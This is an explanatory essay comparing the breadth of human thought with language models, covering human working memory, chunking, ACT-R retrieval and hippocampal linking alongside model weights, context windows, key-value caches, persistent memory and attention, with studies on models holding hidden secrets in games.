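# Comparing the breadth of human thought with AI systems that have persistent memory and long context

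## The parts of human memory and of a language model

The breadth of a mind or an AI system is how much separately acquired knowledge and experience it uses together. Comparisons of human thought with language models (programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time) are often about breadth. These comparisons tend to go wrong early because "memory" refers to several different things in both humans and language models.

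Suppose a doctor is examining a man with a fever and a rash. As she reads his chart, she remembers a patient from years ago whose rash came from a medicine he had forgotten to mention, and a colleague saying that morning that the laboratory was running slow. She also remembers, for no medical reason, that she has to collect her mother's tablets from the pharmacy, which prompts her to ask the man whether he has taken anyone else's pills. Nobody asked her for these memories, and they come from different parts of her life.

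A language model given the same patient file has the whole chart available, and its training covered far more medical writing than any doctor reads. It may well list drug reactions among the likely causes. It has no record of the doctor's old patient unless someone described him in the file or in notes that the software consults, and it has neither the colleague's remark nor the errand to draw on. Its diagnosis need not be worse, since textbook knowledge alone could lead it to ask about other people's pills. But the doctor reached that question through these experiences, which the model cannot do because its parts differ from those of human memory.

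### What the doctor has

Working memory is the small set of items a person holds and manipulates at one moment. A doctor examining a patient might hold his temperature, the look of his rash and the question she is about to ask. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) puts the capacity of working memory at around four items and its duration at about 15 to 20 seconds, unless the person keeps rehearsing them.

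Anything older belongs to long-term memory, which seems to have no size limit that a person could reach in a lifetime. Episodic memory holds events a person has lived through, such as the old case and the colleague's remark. Semantic memory holds facts and meanings, such as the fact that some antibiotics cause rashes. Procedural memory holds skills, like feeling for a swollen gland, which people can perform much better than they can describe. The errand relies on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, and Finley notes that this has no clear place in the standard scheme.

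Retrieval moves an item from long-term memory into working memory, usually because something in the present acts as a cue. The doctor's cue was the rash in front of her, and she remembered without searching her past for rashes. A cue can bring back something useless for the current task as easily as something useful.

Some psychologists deny that there is a separate short-term store. Nelson Cowan, for example, holds that short-term storage is just the active part of long-term memory. Norris (2017), in *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*, answers with counterexamples. The sequence "1, 3, 1" contains the digit 1 twice, and activating the stored digits 1 and 3 would record neither the repetition nor the order. People can also repeat a nonsense word like "blontestaping" straight after hearing it, though long-term memory contains no such word to activate. Some patients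 can hold only two to four spoken items but have mostly intact long-term memory, and others have the opposite damage. Cowan replied by adding pointers and a way of binding items to roles within a single system. Norris (2019), in *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store*, regards these additions as a short-term store under another name. The dispute probably doesn't matter much for measuring breadth, because on either view only a few items are active at once. The two sides disagree about whether that limit is the capacity of a separate store or a cap on how much of long-term memory can be active together.

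### What the model has

A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training sets. They hold the model's general knowledge and skills. A tutorial from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this parametric memory and explains that the model picked up facts as a side effect of learning to predict text. Using a model does not change its weights. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that queries leave no record in the model of earlier interactions.

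The context window is the text that a model can attend to in one run. Its size is measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. The window holds the patient file, the doctor's question and the model's own answer as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's current models take up to a million tokens. A chat has continuity because each new turn gives the model the whole history so far plus the latest message. When the window nears its limit, the software can use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue.

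The key-value cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each layer of the network computes for every token the model processes. When the model processes a later token, each layer compares it with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then takes in their values. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a content-addressable memory, meaning that it retrieves items by matching their contents, somewhat as a cue prompts recall in a person. Storing the keys and values avoids recomputing them for every new token. The cache adds no information beyond the text and the model's weights, because running the model on the same text again would rebuild it.

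Persistent memory is information that a system keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones. Most products store it outside the model, as notes, files or past conversations, and software copies selected pieces into the context window. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Without persistent memory, a model starts each session with only its weights and the text it receives, which is why *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls models "natively stateless".

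The four parts have very different fates when the doctor closes the program:

| Part | After the session ends | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay exactly as they were | Every user of that model |
| Context window | Ends with the session, though a transcript may survive as a file | One conversation |
| Key-value cache | Ends too, though a provider may keep a copy for a while to make repeated text cheaper | As a rule, one conversation |
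| Persistent memory | Stays until somebody deletes or replaces it | One account, or one project within it |

Only persistent memory both outlasts the session and is specific to one user's history. If a model brings up an earlier patient while reading a new patient's chart, and nobody has pasted in the earlier case, that information must come from persistent memory.

### Three measures of breadth

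How much was going on in the doctor's head at once depends on whether one counts only what she was aware of. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988, gives a reason to count conscious and unconscious processing separately. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as those for vision, grammar and balance, mostly outside awareness. A few contents at a time enter a shared workspace, which makes them available to all the other processes, so that the person can talk about them and reason with them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neural version they helped to develop, in which neurons with long-range connections form the workspace and a content enters it through a sudden, self-amplifying "ignition". Some experimental evidence counts against the theory. Ferrante,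 Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested both theories in 256 people, using predictions that supporters of each had helped to fix in advance. They generally did not find the ignition in prefrontal cortex that workspace theory predicts when an image disappears. Integrated information theory also failed a central prediction, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. The measurements of span and concurrency need only the theory's outline, in which many processes run in parallel and very little is shared, and that outline does not depend on whether ignition occurs when an image disappears.

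Span is how much a person holds and combines in one thought, or a model in one pass (one run of its network). The doctor's span includes the fever, the rash and the old case when she weighs them in a single judgement. Reach is how much of their past a person or system can use, whatever the current task. Her reach includes the patient from years ago and the family errand, since both were available to her while she read the chart. Concurrency is how many lines of thought run at the same time and affect one another. The errand would be an example if it was already affecting her thinking below her awareness while she read, and changed what she asked next, though her own account could hardly settle whether this happened.

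A model can score high on one measure and low on another. With a million-token window and no persistent memory, it might have an enormous span but no access to what it did yesterday. Its weights still make the results of training available in every conversation, so its reach over general knowledge is very wide even when it has no reach over its own working history. A fair comparison has to report these two kinds of reach separately.

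That working history requires task-independent memory, which is persistent memory available in every task rather than loaded for one. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives an example in which a user once mentioned liking Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI's project-only memory, by contrast, persists but is tied to one job, because chats in a project can refer to one another but to nothing outside it. A doctor who kept one such project per patient would prevent ChatGPT from using the old case when she asked about the new one.

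She might have no choice. In OpenAI's healthcare product, the newer form of memory that draws on past chats is off by default, and the company tells users not to enter protected health information when they use it. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it limits the information available to the model, regardless of the model's ability. Even when past chats are available, OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search them for every response. It does so only when the context is likely to improve the response. ChatGPT would have been unlikely to search for the mother's tablets before anyone had connected them to the rash.

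### Why the usual equations fail

Much writing on AI memory treats the context window as the model's working memory and the weights as its long-term memory. *AI Meets Brain* makes both comparisons, and Anthropic also describes the window as a "working memory". In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to brain regions, likening the weights to the neocortex, retrieval from outside stores to the hippocampus, and an agent's own running memory to the prefrontal cortex. They follow complementary learning systems theory, which distinguishes fast learning from slow learning. These comparisons are useful as a first sketch but misleading as a premise for judging breadth, because each machine part has some features that its supposed human counterpart lacks and is missing others that the counterpart has.

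The context window is far larger and more exact than human working memory. A window of a million tokens can hold several long novels word for word. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on memory tasks from human psychology, and they performed close to ceiling. To get a human-like bottleneck, the researchers had to build a separate memory module limited to about four chunks. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested smaller windows, cutting them from 188 trials of a learning game to as few as 12. Most models then played worse, but their choice of goals became no more like people's. The researchers call the trimmed window a crude approximation of human memory limits.

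The context window also differs from short-term memory in how long it holds information. At the end of a half-hour appointment, what the patient said at the start is still in the model's window, but for the doctor it passed into long-term memory within about twenty seconds. The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*, an essay on neuroscience and AI, proposes a "long-term working memory" that keeps the thread of a lecture or an article over hours, and compares it with the growing input of a language model. The brain mechanism it suggests is speculative, but the idea seems a closer match to the context window than a store that lasts a few seconds.

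People, however, can hold something in mind without saying it, and a text window doesn't guarantee that a model can. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. A player who has settled on a number says yes to exactly one of these questions, so the probabilities of a yes should add up to 1 across all ten. Eleven of the models answered no to almost everything, so their totals were below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.085. If it had settled on a number, its total would also have been close to 1 for other ranges, but it was 2.18 for a range of three numbers and 0.08 for a range of twenty.

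Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be able to avoid the problem. On recent Claude models, Anthropic keeps the model's earlier "thinking" text in the context window by default, so a model could write its number there and consult it on the next turn. This would win the game, but it would be closer to reading a note than to holding a number in mind. A model could in principle manage without the note, because the key-value cache can carry forward intermediate results that the model hasn't written out. The tests suggest only that most of the tested models did not use the cache in that way.

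If anything in a model is comparable to working memory, the better candidate is probably its internal activity during a pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a small, changing set of representations inside a Claude model that the model can report on and reason with, while much of its fluent, routine processing runs without them. They do not claim to have found the brain's whole architecture in the model. A transformer, the network design behind these models, has no obviously separate input processors and no loops that feed activity back within a pass.

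The second equation, of the weights with long-term memory, is no more accurate. The weights contain more general knowledge than a person could acquire in a lifetime, but they are the same for every user and hold no record of what the model did last week. Dehaene and Naccache count this as a lack of episodic memory, because a conversation leaves the model's long-term connections unchanged. The appointment, by contrast, slightly changes the doctor's long-term memory.

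Researchers disagree about which kind of human memory the knowledge in a model's weights resembles. Jia and colleagues liken it to the semantic knowledge and skills of the neocortex. *Position* (2026), which argues for giving models an explicit memory, treats all of it as implicit memory, the kind that builds up through repetition and produces automatic responses, like the next note of a rehearsed tune. Training may work this way, much as a person learns a skill, but the contents of the weights look more like semantic memory. Psychologists generally count a fact that a person can state as explicit memory, and stating facts is a large part of what people use models for.

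Human long-term memory also includes the kind of information that an AI system stores outside its weights. The closest equivalent to the doctor's old case is a stored note, which a user can delete and which has no effect until software copies it into the context window. Conversations can change the weights only through training, which is slow. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. But this training changes a model that other people share, and it doesn't give the user back a memory of a particular conversation.

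### The order of the measurements

Because the parts of human memory do not match those of a language model, the two have to be compared one measure at a time. The first measure is span, which is how much a person can hold and combine in one thought, or a model in one pass. The size of a model's context window can exaggerate its span, so the second question is how much of a long context the model really uses. The questions about reach are whether what a system met in one task helps it in the next, and whether it can go on learning from experience after training without losing what it had. Concurrency concerns how many lines of thought run together in a person or an AI system, and whether they affect one another. The doctor's errand raises the question of whether anything in an AI system comes up unasked and proves to matter. We need those answers before we can ask how the measurements combine,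 and how much of the gap in breadth a longer window, a stored memory or further learning would close.

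## What a person can hold and combine in one thought

The oldest way to measure memory span is to read someone a list of digits, one per second, and ask them to repeat it in order. If they get it right, the next list is one digit longer. Most adults reach about seven. Seven became the familiar figure for short-term memory after George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two", though Miller did not take the number very seriously. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, calls it "probably a rhetorical device". Drawing on a wide range of experiments, Cowan estimates the limit at about four.

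### Why four rather than seven

Both numbers count chunks. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that have strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use at the time. Someone who hears the letters f-b-i-c-b-s-i-b-m-i-r-s as a plain string has twelve chunks to remember, but only four if they notice the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS.

A digit-span score doesn't show how many chunks the person used, because the digits 1-9-4-5 may be four items or one year. People also repeat lists silently to themselves, which seems to take little attention once started, so a person could recall eight digits by silently repeating five and holding only three in mind. Cowan calls a score like this a compound estimate. To estimate the underlying capacity, he collected experiments that made grouping and silent repetition difficult. In some, people had to keep repeating a single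 word while the list was playing. In others, they saw a large array of items too briefly to group them. A limit also appears in counting, where people are quick up to about four objects and then become slower and less accurate. When people name all the fruits they can think of, the names come in bursts of about five or fewer. The average across these tasks is three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six.

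Cowan's argument is somewhat circular. Few of the experiments measured chunks directly, so he assumed that each item was one chunk wherever the conditions seemed to prevent grouping. He defends this assumption by pointing to how well the resulting numbers agree. The agreement is impressive, but he also left out tasks that didn't meet his conditions.

He left out the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier. They have to update the whole set with every new item, which probably uses up some of the capacity the test is supposed to measure. That may be why the task is hard even when *n* is three. A low n-back score is therefore a poor measure of how much a person can hold in mind.

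Change detection gives a more direct count. A set of coloured squares appears for a fraction of a second, the screen goes blank, and one square returns in either its old colour or a new one. Suppose the person holds K of the N squares. The chance that the tested square is among them is K/N, and otherwise the person guesses. Guessing "changed" adds the same amount to the hit rate (real changes that the person reports) and to the false-alarm rate (changes reported when there were none). Subtracting one rate from the other removes the guesses and gives:

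K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With eight squares, 70% hits and 20% false alarms, K is 4. The formula assumes that a person either remembers a square or doesn't. Some researchers think people instead divide a limited memory resource among all the squares, so that each extra square makes their memory of the others less precise.

The number of items a person can hold also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of around eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four to five colours and only one to two shaded cubes. Someone defending a limit of four chunks could reply that silent repetition inflates the scores for digits and words, and that a shaded cube is really several chunks. The first point has support from *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, which reports that when Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition, people recalled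 about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. The second point is weaker, because if a chunk can be any size, a limit of four can be made to fit almost any score.

 A cube counts as several chunks only if someone has shown that separately.

The disagreement matters little for judging breadth, though, since none of these estimates is close to twenty. Combining items may be even harder than holding them. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to match written statements about interacting variables to graphs. One statement described how the sugar in a cake depended on its country and on whether it contained chocolate or cream. Performance fell as the number of variables rose, and with five variables people did no better than chance.

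### How four chunks can carry so much

A thought that holds only about four things can still be broad if each of them is large. In the best-known demonstration, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained one young man, SF, on the digit-span task. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span rose from 7 digits to 79. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, followed him to 82 digits over 264 sessions and worked out how he did it.

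For the first four days SF, like everyone else, reached eight or nine digits and said he could go no further. On the fifth day he got past ten. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear the digits as running times, so 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record. Later he treated groups that could not be times as ages, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. To test this account, the researchers gave him digits that could not be running times, and his span dropped by about 20%. It rose by more than 25% when all the digits made running times.

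His short-term memory had not grown. He almost always coded digits in groups of three or four, and his span for consonants did not increase. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, because the rest were already in long-term memory. With enough practice, he could recall nearly every group from an hour's session after it ended.

SF also needed to recall the groups in order. Before each list he decided how to divide it, with groups of digits inside larger groups, and he attached each running time to a place in that plan, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure. Another trainee coded digits as dates and times of day, and at first she improved about as fast as SF. But she tried to hold all her codes in short-term memory instead of a retrieval structure, so she stopped improving at four groups, or about 18 digits,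 and eventually gave up.

In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this explanation to skilled work in general, including chess, medicine and ordinary reading. They called the mechanism long-term working memory. An expert stores the results of each step of thinking in long-term memory and keeps only a few cues active, each giving quick access to a large body of material. On this account, "drug reaction" might take up one of the doctor's four places while giving her access to everything she knows about drug reactions.

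Interruptions are a good test of whether people hold material only in short-term memory, because they should erase it if so. Chess players who do another task between seeing a position and recalling it forget very little. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, also reports newer experiments in which long, demanding interruptions impaired reading comprehension, at least in people with low working-memory scores. He argues that some forgetting is not a strong objection to the idea of long-term storage, because the surprising result was always how much people remembered.

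Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, accepts that experts store information quickly but doubts that they generally do it as SF did. If chess masters had a ready-made structure with a place for every square, they should be able to fill it with randomly placed pieces. They can't. After a brief look at a random position they recall about 5.5 pieces out of 25, though they remember real positions almost perfectly after five seconds. Gobet thinks that general-purpose retrieval structures belong to people who set out to improve their memory, and that chess masters rely on familiar patterns, some with slots for details that vary. His evidence on random positions seems to me-

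rit a narrower version of the theory, in which experts get quick access to long-term memory only for material that fits what they already know.

A person can also remember a lot about a domain without being able to think in it. Delaney describes a woman with no chess experience who learned to memorise chess positions in 50 hours of training. She could use what she had stored only to reconstruct the positions, and it did not help her play.

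### How a cue finds a memory

All of this depends on a few cues finding the right material quickly. ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that John Anderson and his colleagues developed, offers a precise account of how they might. Every stored fact *i* has an activation, which determines whether a person can retrieve it and how fast:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Bᵢ is the fact's base level, which reflects how often and how recently the person has used it. In *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, Brasoveanu (2015) calculates it by adding up 1/√t for each past use, where t is the time since that use, and taking the logarithm of the sum. One use 100 seconds ago gives a base level of ln(0.1), or −2.3. Four uses 100 seconds ago give ln(0.4), or −0.9.

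Wⱼ is the attention that cue *j* receives. The cues share a fixed total equally, so each irrelevant cue weakens the useful ones. Sⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from the cue to the fact. The *ACT-R Tutorial (2005)* sets it at S − ln(fanⱼ), where S is a constant and the fan is the number of facts that involve the cue, plus one for the cue's association with itself.

Applied to the doctor, retrieval would run as follows:

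1. The things she is attending to, such as the rash and the blank space under "medicines" on the chart, act as cues.
2. Activation spreads from each cue to every memory linked to it, all at the same time.
3. Each memory adds what it receives to its base level.
4. The memory with the highest total comes to mind, if it passes a threshold. A higher total brings it to mind sooner.
5. That memory is now in working memory and can act as a cue for the next retrieval.

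The old case can come to mind even when its link to each cue is weak. The rash is linked to hundreds of patients and the blank space to many more, but both cues activate the memory of the man who forgot to mention his medicine.

The equation predicts slower retrieval from cues linked to more facts, because each link weakens as facts are added. This is the fan effect, which Anderson reported in 1974. People learned sentences such as "a lawyer is in the park", with each person and place appearing in one, two or three sentences, and then had to recognise the sentences they had learned. A worked example can use a base level of 0, S = 1.6, and attention of 0.5 for each of the two cues, the person and the place. Retrieval time is 0.845 + 0.63 × e^(−A) seconds, where the 0.845 seconds covers reading the sentence and pressing a key.

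| Facts per cue | Strength of each link | Activation of the sentence | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 − ln 2 = 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.10 s |
| 2 | 1.6 − ln 3 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.23 s |
| 3 | 1.6 − ln 4 = 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.35 s |

Anderson's subjects took 1.111 seconds with one fact per cue and 1.357 seconds with three. The constants in this example fit his data, so the close match is not an independent test of the model.

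The same constants give implausible results for everyday cues. With a hundred facts per cue, the predicted time is nearly 14 seconds, much longer than people need to recall where their mother was born. Frequent use would raise the base level of such a fact and shorten the predicted time. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues note in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* that the model explains the fan effect well for one to four facts per cue, but that little is known about its predictions at realistic scales.

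The fan effect suggests why SF's method worked. Each place in his plan was linked to very few groups of digits, so the cues seldom competed. Psychologists once thought long-term memory was too slow and unreliable to support moment-to-moment thinking. Delaney credits Chase and Ericsson with showing that it becomes unreliable when the available cues don't single out one memory.

### How separate episodes become linked

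After finding a memory, a person still has to connect it with another one. Much of this connecting seems to depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobes, which binds together the parts of an event as a person lives through it. Later, one part can bring back the rest, which is called pattern completion. Most theories assign this process to CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose neurons have many connections with one another. A cue that reactivates some of the neurons for an event can therefore reactivate the others.

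Pattern completion can join two events that share an element. Researchers study this with associative inference tasks, in which a person or animal learns that A goes with B, later learns that B goes with C, and is then tested on A and C, which never appeared together. *Conservation of Hippocampal Memory Function in Rats and Humans* (Bunsey and Eichenbaum, 1996) describes a version in which rats learned pairs of smells by digging in scented sand for a reward. Healthy rats that had learned both sets of pairs chose C when they smelled A. Rats with damage to the hippocampus learned the pairs but showed no sign of the inference.

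To make the inference, a person could store the pairs separately, then retrieve both and work out the answer when asked, which would take up space in working memory. Or the person could recall A while learning B–C and store all three together. Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston looked for this earlier linking in *Hippocampal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Activation during Retrieval-Mediated Learning Supports Novel Inference* (2012) by scanning people's brains while they learned overlapping pairs of pictures. During the B–C pairs, brain activity showed signs of the earlier, related pictures, and stronger signs were associated with better answers about A and C later. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that people do some of the combining in advance.

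Combining memories in advance would matter a great deal for span, because a merged memory might later take up one place in working memory instead of two. The doctor may have linked forgotten medicines with rashes years ago, when she treated the earlier patient. But these experiments use a few simple items that obviously share an element, so we can't infer from them how many of a person's real experiences become linked this way. People often miss the connection when two situations share only an underlying structure.

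### What the same processes cost

Linking memories of separate episodes can also distort them. In *Flexible Retrieval*, Carpenter and Schacter (2017) showed participants pairs of scenes in which different people appeared with the same object in different rooms. After correctly inferring that the two people were connected, participants were more likely to misremember details from one scene, such as the appearance of the furniture, as part of the other. This did not happen when they were tested on the details before the inference, so combining the episodes to make the inference seems to have produced the false memories.

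Forgetting limits which episodes a person can combine. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned long lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less work it took to relearn them later. He forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Crump Lab's textbook chapter *Memory I* reports that Murre and Dros repeated his procedure in 2015 and found similar results. ACT-R's base level declines in the same general way. For a fact used once, it falls from −2.3 after 100 seconds to −4.6 after nearly three hours, and then takes more than eleven days to fall by the same amount again. The doctor would need strong cues to recall an old case after years of not thinking about it.

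Expert knowledge can also restrict thinking. Delaney cites research in which chess masters recognised familiar patterns at first sight, and these patterns then constrained their later thinking about the position. A large chunk saves space in working memory, but it also includes an interpretation, and the expert may not go back to examine the parts.

### Many memories behind a thought and few in it

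The evidence supports the idea that many memories can influence a thought, but not that a person can consider many of them together. It therefore doesn't support the description, which people sometimes give, of human thought as integrating many independent memories at once. Activation spreads to a great many stored facts and events in parallel, so they can all affect which one comes to mind. Years of practice also determine what a person can treat as a single chunk. By then, the memories involved are often not independent, because some of them merged when the person learned them.

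A person can deliberately compare only about four chunks at once, and fewer if the comparison is complicated. A doctor who says she weighed ten old cases before making a diagnosis may be right, but she probably did it over several minutes, recalling a few cases at a time and carrying forward a conclusion from each comparison.

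## What a language model can hold and combine in one pass

A person can compare about four chunks of information at once. A language model can have a million tokens in its context window, and none of them fade while it works. But a doctor can have a patient's whole chart open and base her judgement on only a few lines, and a model might similarly combine only a small part of its context. How much it combines depends on what happens inside a pass, where an operation called attention brings separate pieces of text together.

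### How attention blends a text

Besides the key and value that go into the key-value cache, each layer computes a query for every token. The query is a list of numbers that represents what kind of earlier information would be relevant at that point. The layer compares the query with the key of every token so far, including the current one, and blends the values according to how well the keys match:

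output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the query and a key number by number and adds up the results, so it is high when the two lists match. The number of entries in each list is d, and dividing by √d stops the scores from becoming extreme when the lists are long. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum gives weights aⱼ that add up to 1. (These attention weights change with every text, unlike the weights that training fixes.)

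Suppose the chart contains the note "rash after penicillin", each word is one token, and the model is processing "penicillin". In this invented example, each list has four entries, and the query for that token is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | q·k | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| after | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |
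| penicillin | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (2, 2) + 0.245 × (0, 10) = (6.83, 2.63). About two-thirds of the weight is on "rash", so information about the rash is available at the position of "penicillin".

The layer adds this output to a running vector for the token, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The fact that penicillin often causes rashes isn't in the note, so it has to come from the trained weights. These weights determine the queries, keys and values, and they also make up a second part of each layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. A real model repeats both steps through many layers, with many sets of queries, keys and values in each.

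Every earlier token can therefore contribute to a single step. But the attention weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, much as cues share a fixed total of attention in ACT-R. If a million tokens had equal scores, each would get a millionth of the weight. The output is a weighted average, which can put the rash and the drug in the same vector, but working out that one probably caused the other takes further processing. Any limit on a model's span is more likely to come from that processing than from the size of the window.

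### Why memory tests mislead

Psychologists' memory tests are a poor way to look for such a limit. In the n-back task, a person has to remember the item from *n* steps ago because it has disappeared. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model still has that item in its context window and only needs to look it up. A model can also look up the list in a digit-span test.

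In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion weights each, the standard memory tests and two tests of mental control. In the card-sorting test, the player uses right-or-wrong feedback to work out whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. In the flanker task, the player responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores its neighbours, which may call for the opposite response.

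| Test | Accuracy of the six models | Typical human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting, with the instructions people get | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker task, conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |

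The researchers conclude that these models have a larger working memory than people but are limited by weak control. The claim about memory is doubtful, because repeating 50 digits that are still in the context window is copying. Scores dropped when the models had to change the material or keep track of a moving position in it. Most of the models did about as well at card sorting as they would have by picking one of the three rules at random each time. Advice on strategy helped, but even then the best score was 52%.

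Writing out intermediate steps helped with one of the control tests. A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B got 91% of the conflicting flanker rows right, versus 47% for the ordinary version. However, it wrote hundreds of tokens to make a choice that takes people half a second or less. On card sorting, the best reasoning model reached only 53%. These models are all small or mid-sized, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The gap between how well models copy a list and how well they work on it seems more likely to last, since the architecture makes copying easy.

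### Holding what the text does not contain

A better test of working memory requires a model to hold information that isn't in the text. The secret-number game does this, and most models failed it by almost never saying yes. Huang and colleagues asked about each number in 200 separate runs and added up the rates of yes answers, which should total 1. Llama 3.1 8B came closest at 0.98, while the far larger 405B version reached 1.195 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.64. When models did say yes, they favoured seven, as people do. A total near 1 is only weak evidence that a model is holding a number, because a model that said yes at random a tenth of the time would get the same total.

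In their second game, Huang and colleagues told a model to imagine an object and then asked up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 games without contradicting itself, and its contradictions in the others tended to come later. The researchers think the models had no object in mind and were checking each answer against their earlier ones, which gets harder as the list grows. That is plausible, though a person might also contradict themselves somewhere in 250 questions.

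The third test was a mathematical magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then mentally move and discard numbers until two remained. These two always match if the model follows the steps correctly. Guessing would produce a match about 10% of the time, and most models did only slightly better than that, or worse. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with matching numbers in 59 of 150 attempts, but in 48 of those it answered seven. Always answering seven would also produce matches, without following the steps. The models in all three tests date from 2024 or early 2025.

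*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the standard chat interface, whichever model is behind it. Suppose a model is hosting a game of Hangman and the board shows two unknown letters followed by "zz". The secret could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the player guesses A. The host must reveal an A if the word is "jazz" and deny it if the word is "fuzz". But a model that conditions only on the visible conversation has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, or picks at random with the same probabilities, and can't always be right in both. The researchers use this to prove that no such agent can guarantee both that the transcript leaves its secret undetermined and that its replies fit one fixed secret.

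The proof assumes that two games with identical transcripts can have different secrets. A model could avoid this assumption by always choosing "jazz" after the same opening and recomputing that choice at every turn. Its replies would be consistent, and nothing in the transcript would reveal the word. So the theorem rules out a free choice of secret, but not every kind of hidden state. The same reasoning applies to the number game, where every run began with the same text, including a prewritten reply claiming that the model had thought of a number. Identical text produces an identical key-value cache, so a number held there would have been the same in every run.

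The models didn't use this workaround in practice. Baldelli and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3, and discarded their reasoning after each turn, as many chat products do. Four turns into a game, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word from a set of five that fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. The ordinary models passed 2% to 12% of their Hangman games. Four existing memory systems passed 0% to 14%, because they are built to store and retrieve what has appeared in the conversation, which didn't include the secret word.

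A private scratchpad largely solved the problem. In the most successful version, the software had the model rewrite a short note after every turn and put it into the next prompt, hidden from the player. Hangman scores rose to between 76% and 100%. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. The note raised the larger GPT-OSS model's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B, which had a strong tendency to reveal the diagnosis, only went from 12% to 18%. Keeping all of a model's earlier reasoning also worked well for Hangman, but used about ten times as much text.

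Baldelli and colleagues also report that three products from late 2025, ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed as Hangman hosts in their ordinary chat interfaces. The theorem no longer applies once a system keeps its hidden reasoning between turns, as Anthropic now does by default for recent models. The failure is therefore easy to fix, but the fix still relies on a written note.

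### The workspace inside a pass

A model that loses its secret between turns might still hold unspoken content while it processes a single token. To find such content in Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which looks for representations that the model could put into words. It works like this:

1. Take the running vector at some layer and token. A small change to it alters the vectors in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The matrix that describes these effects is the Jacobian.
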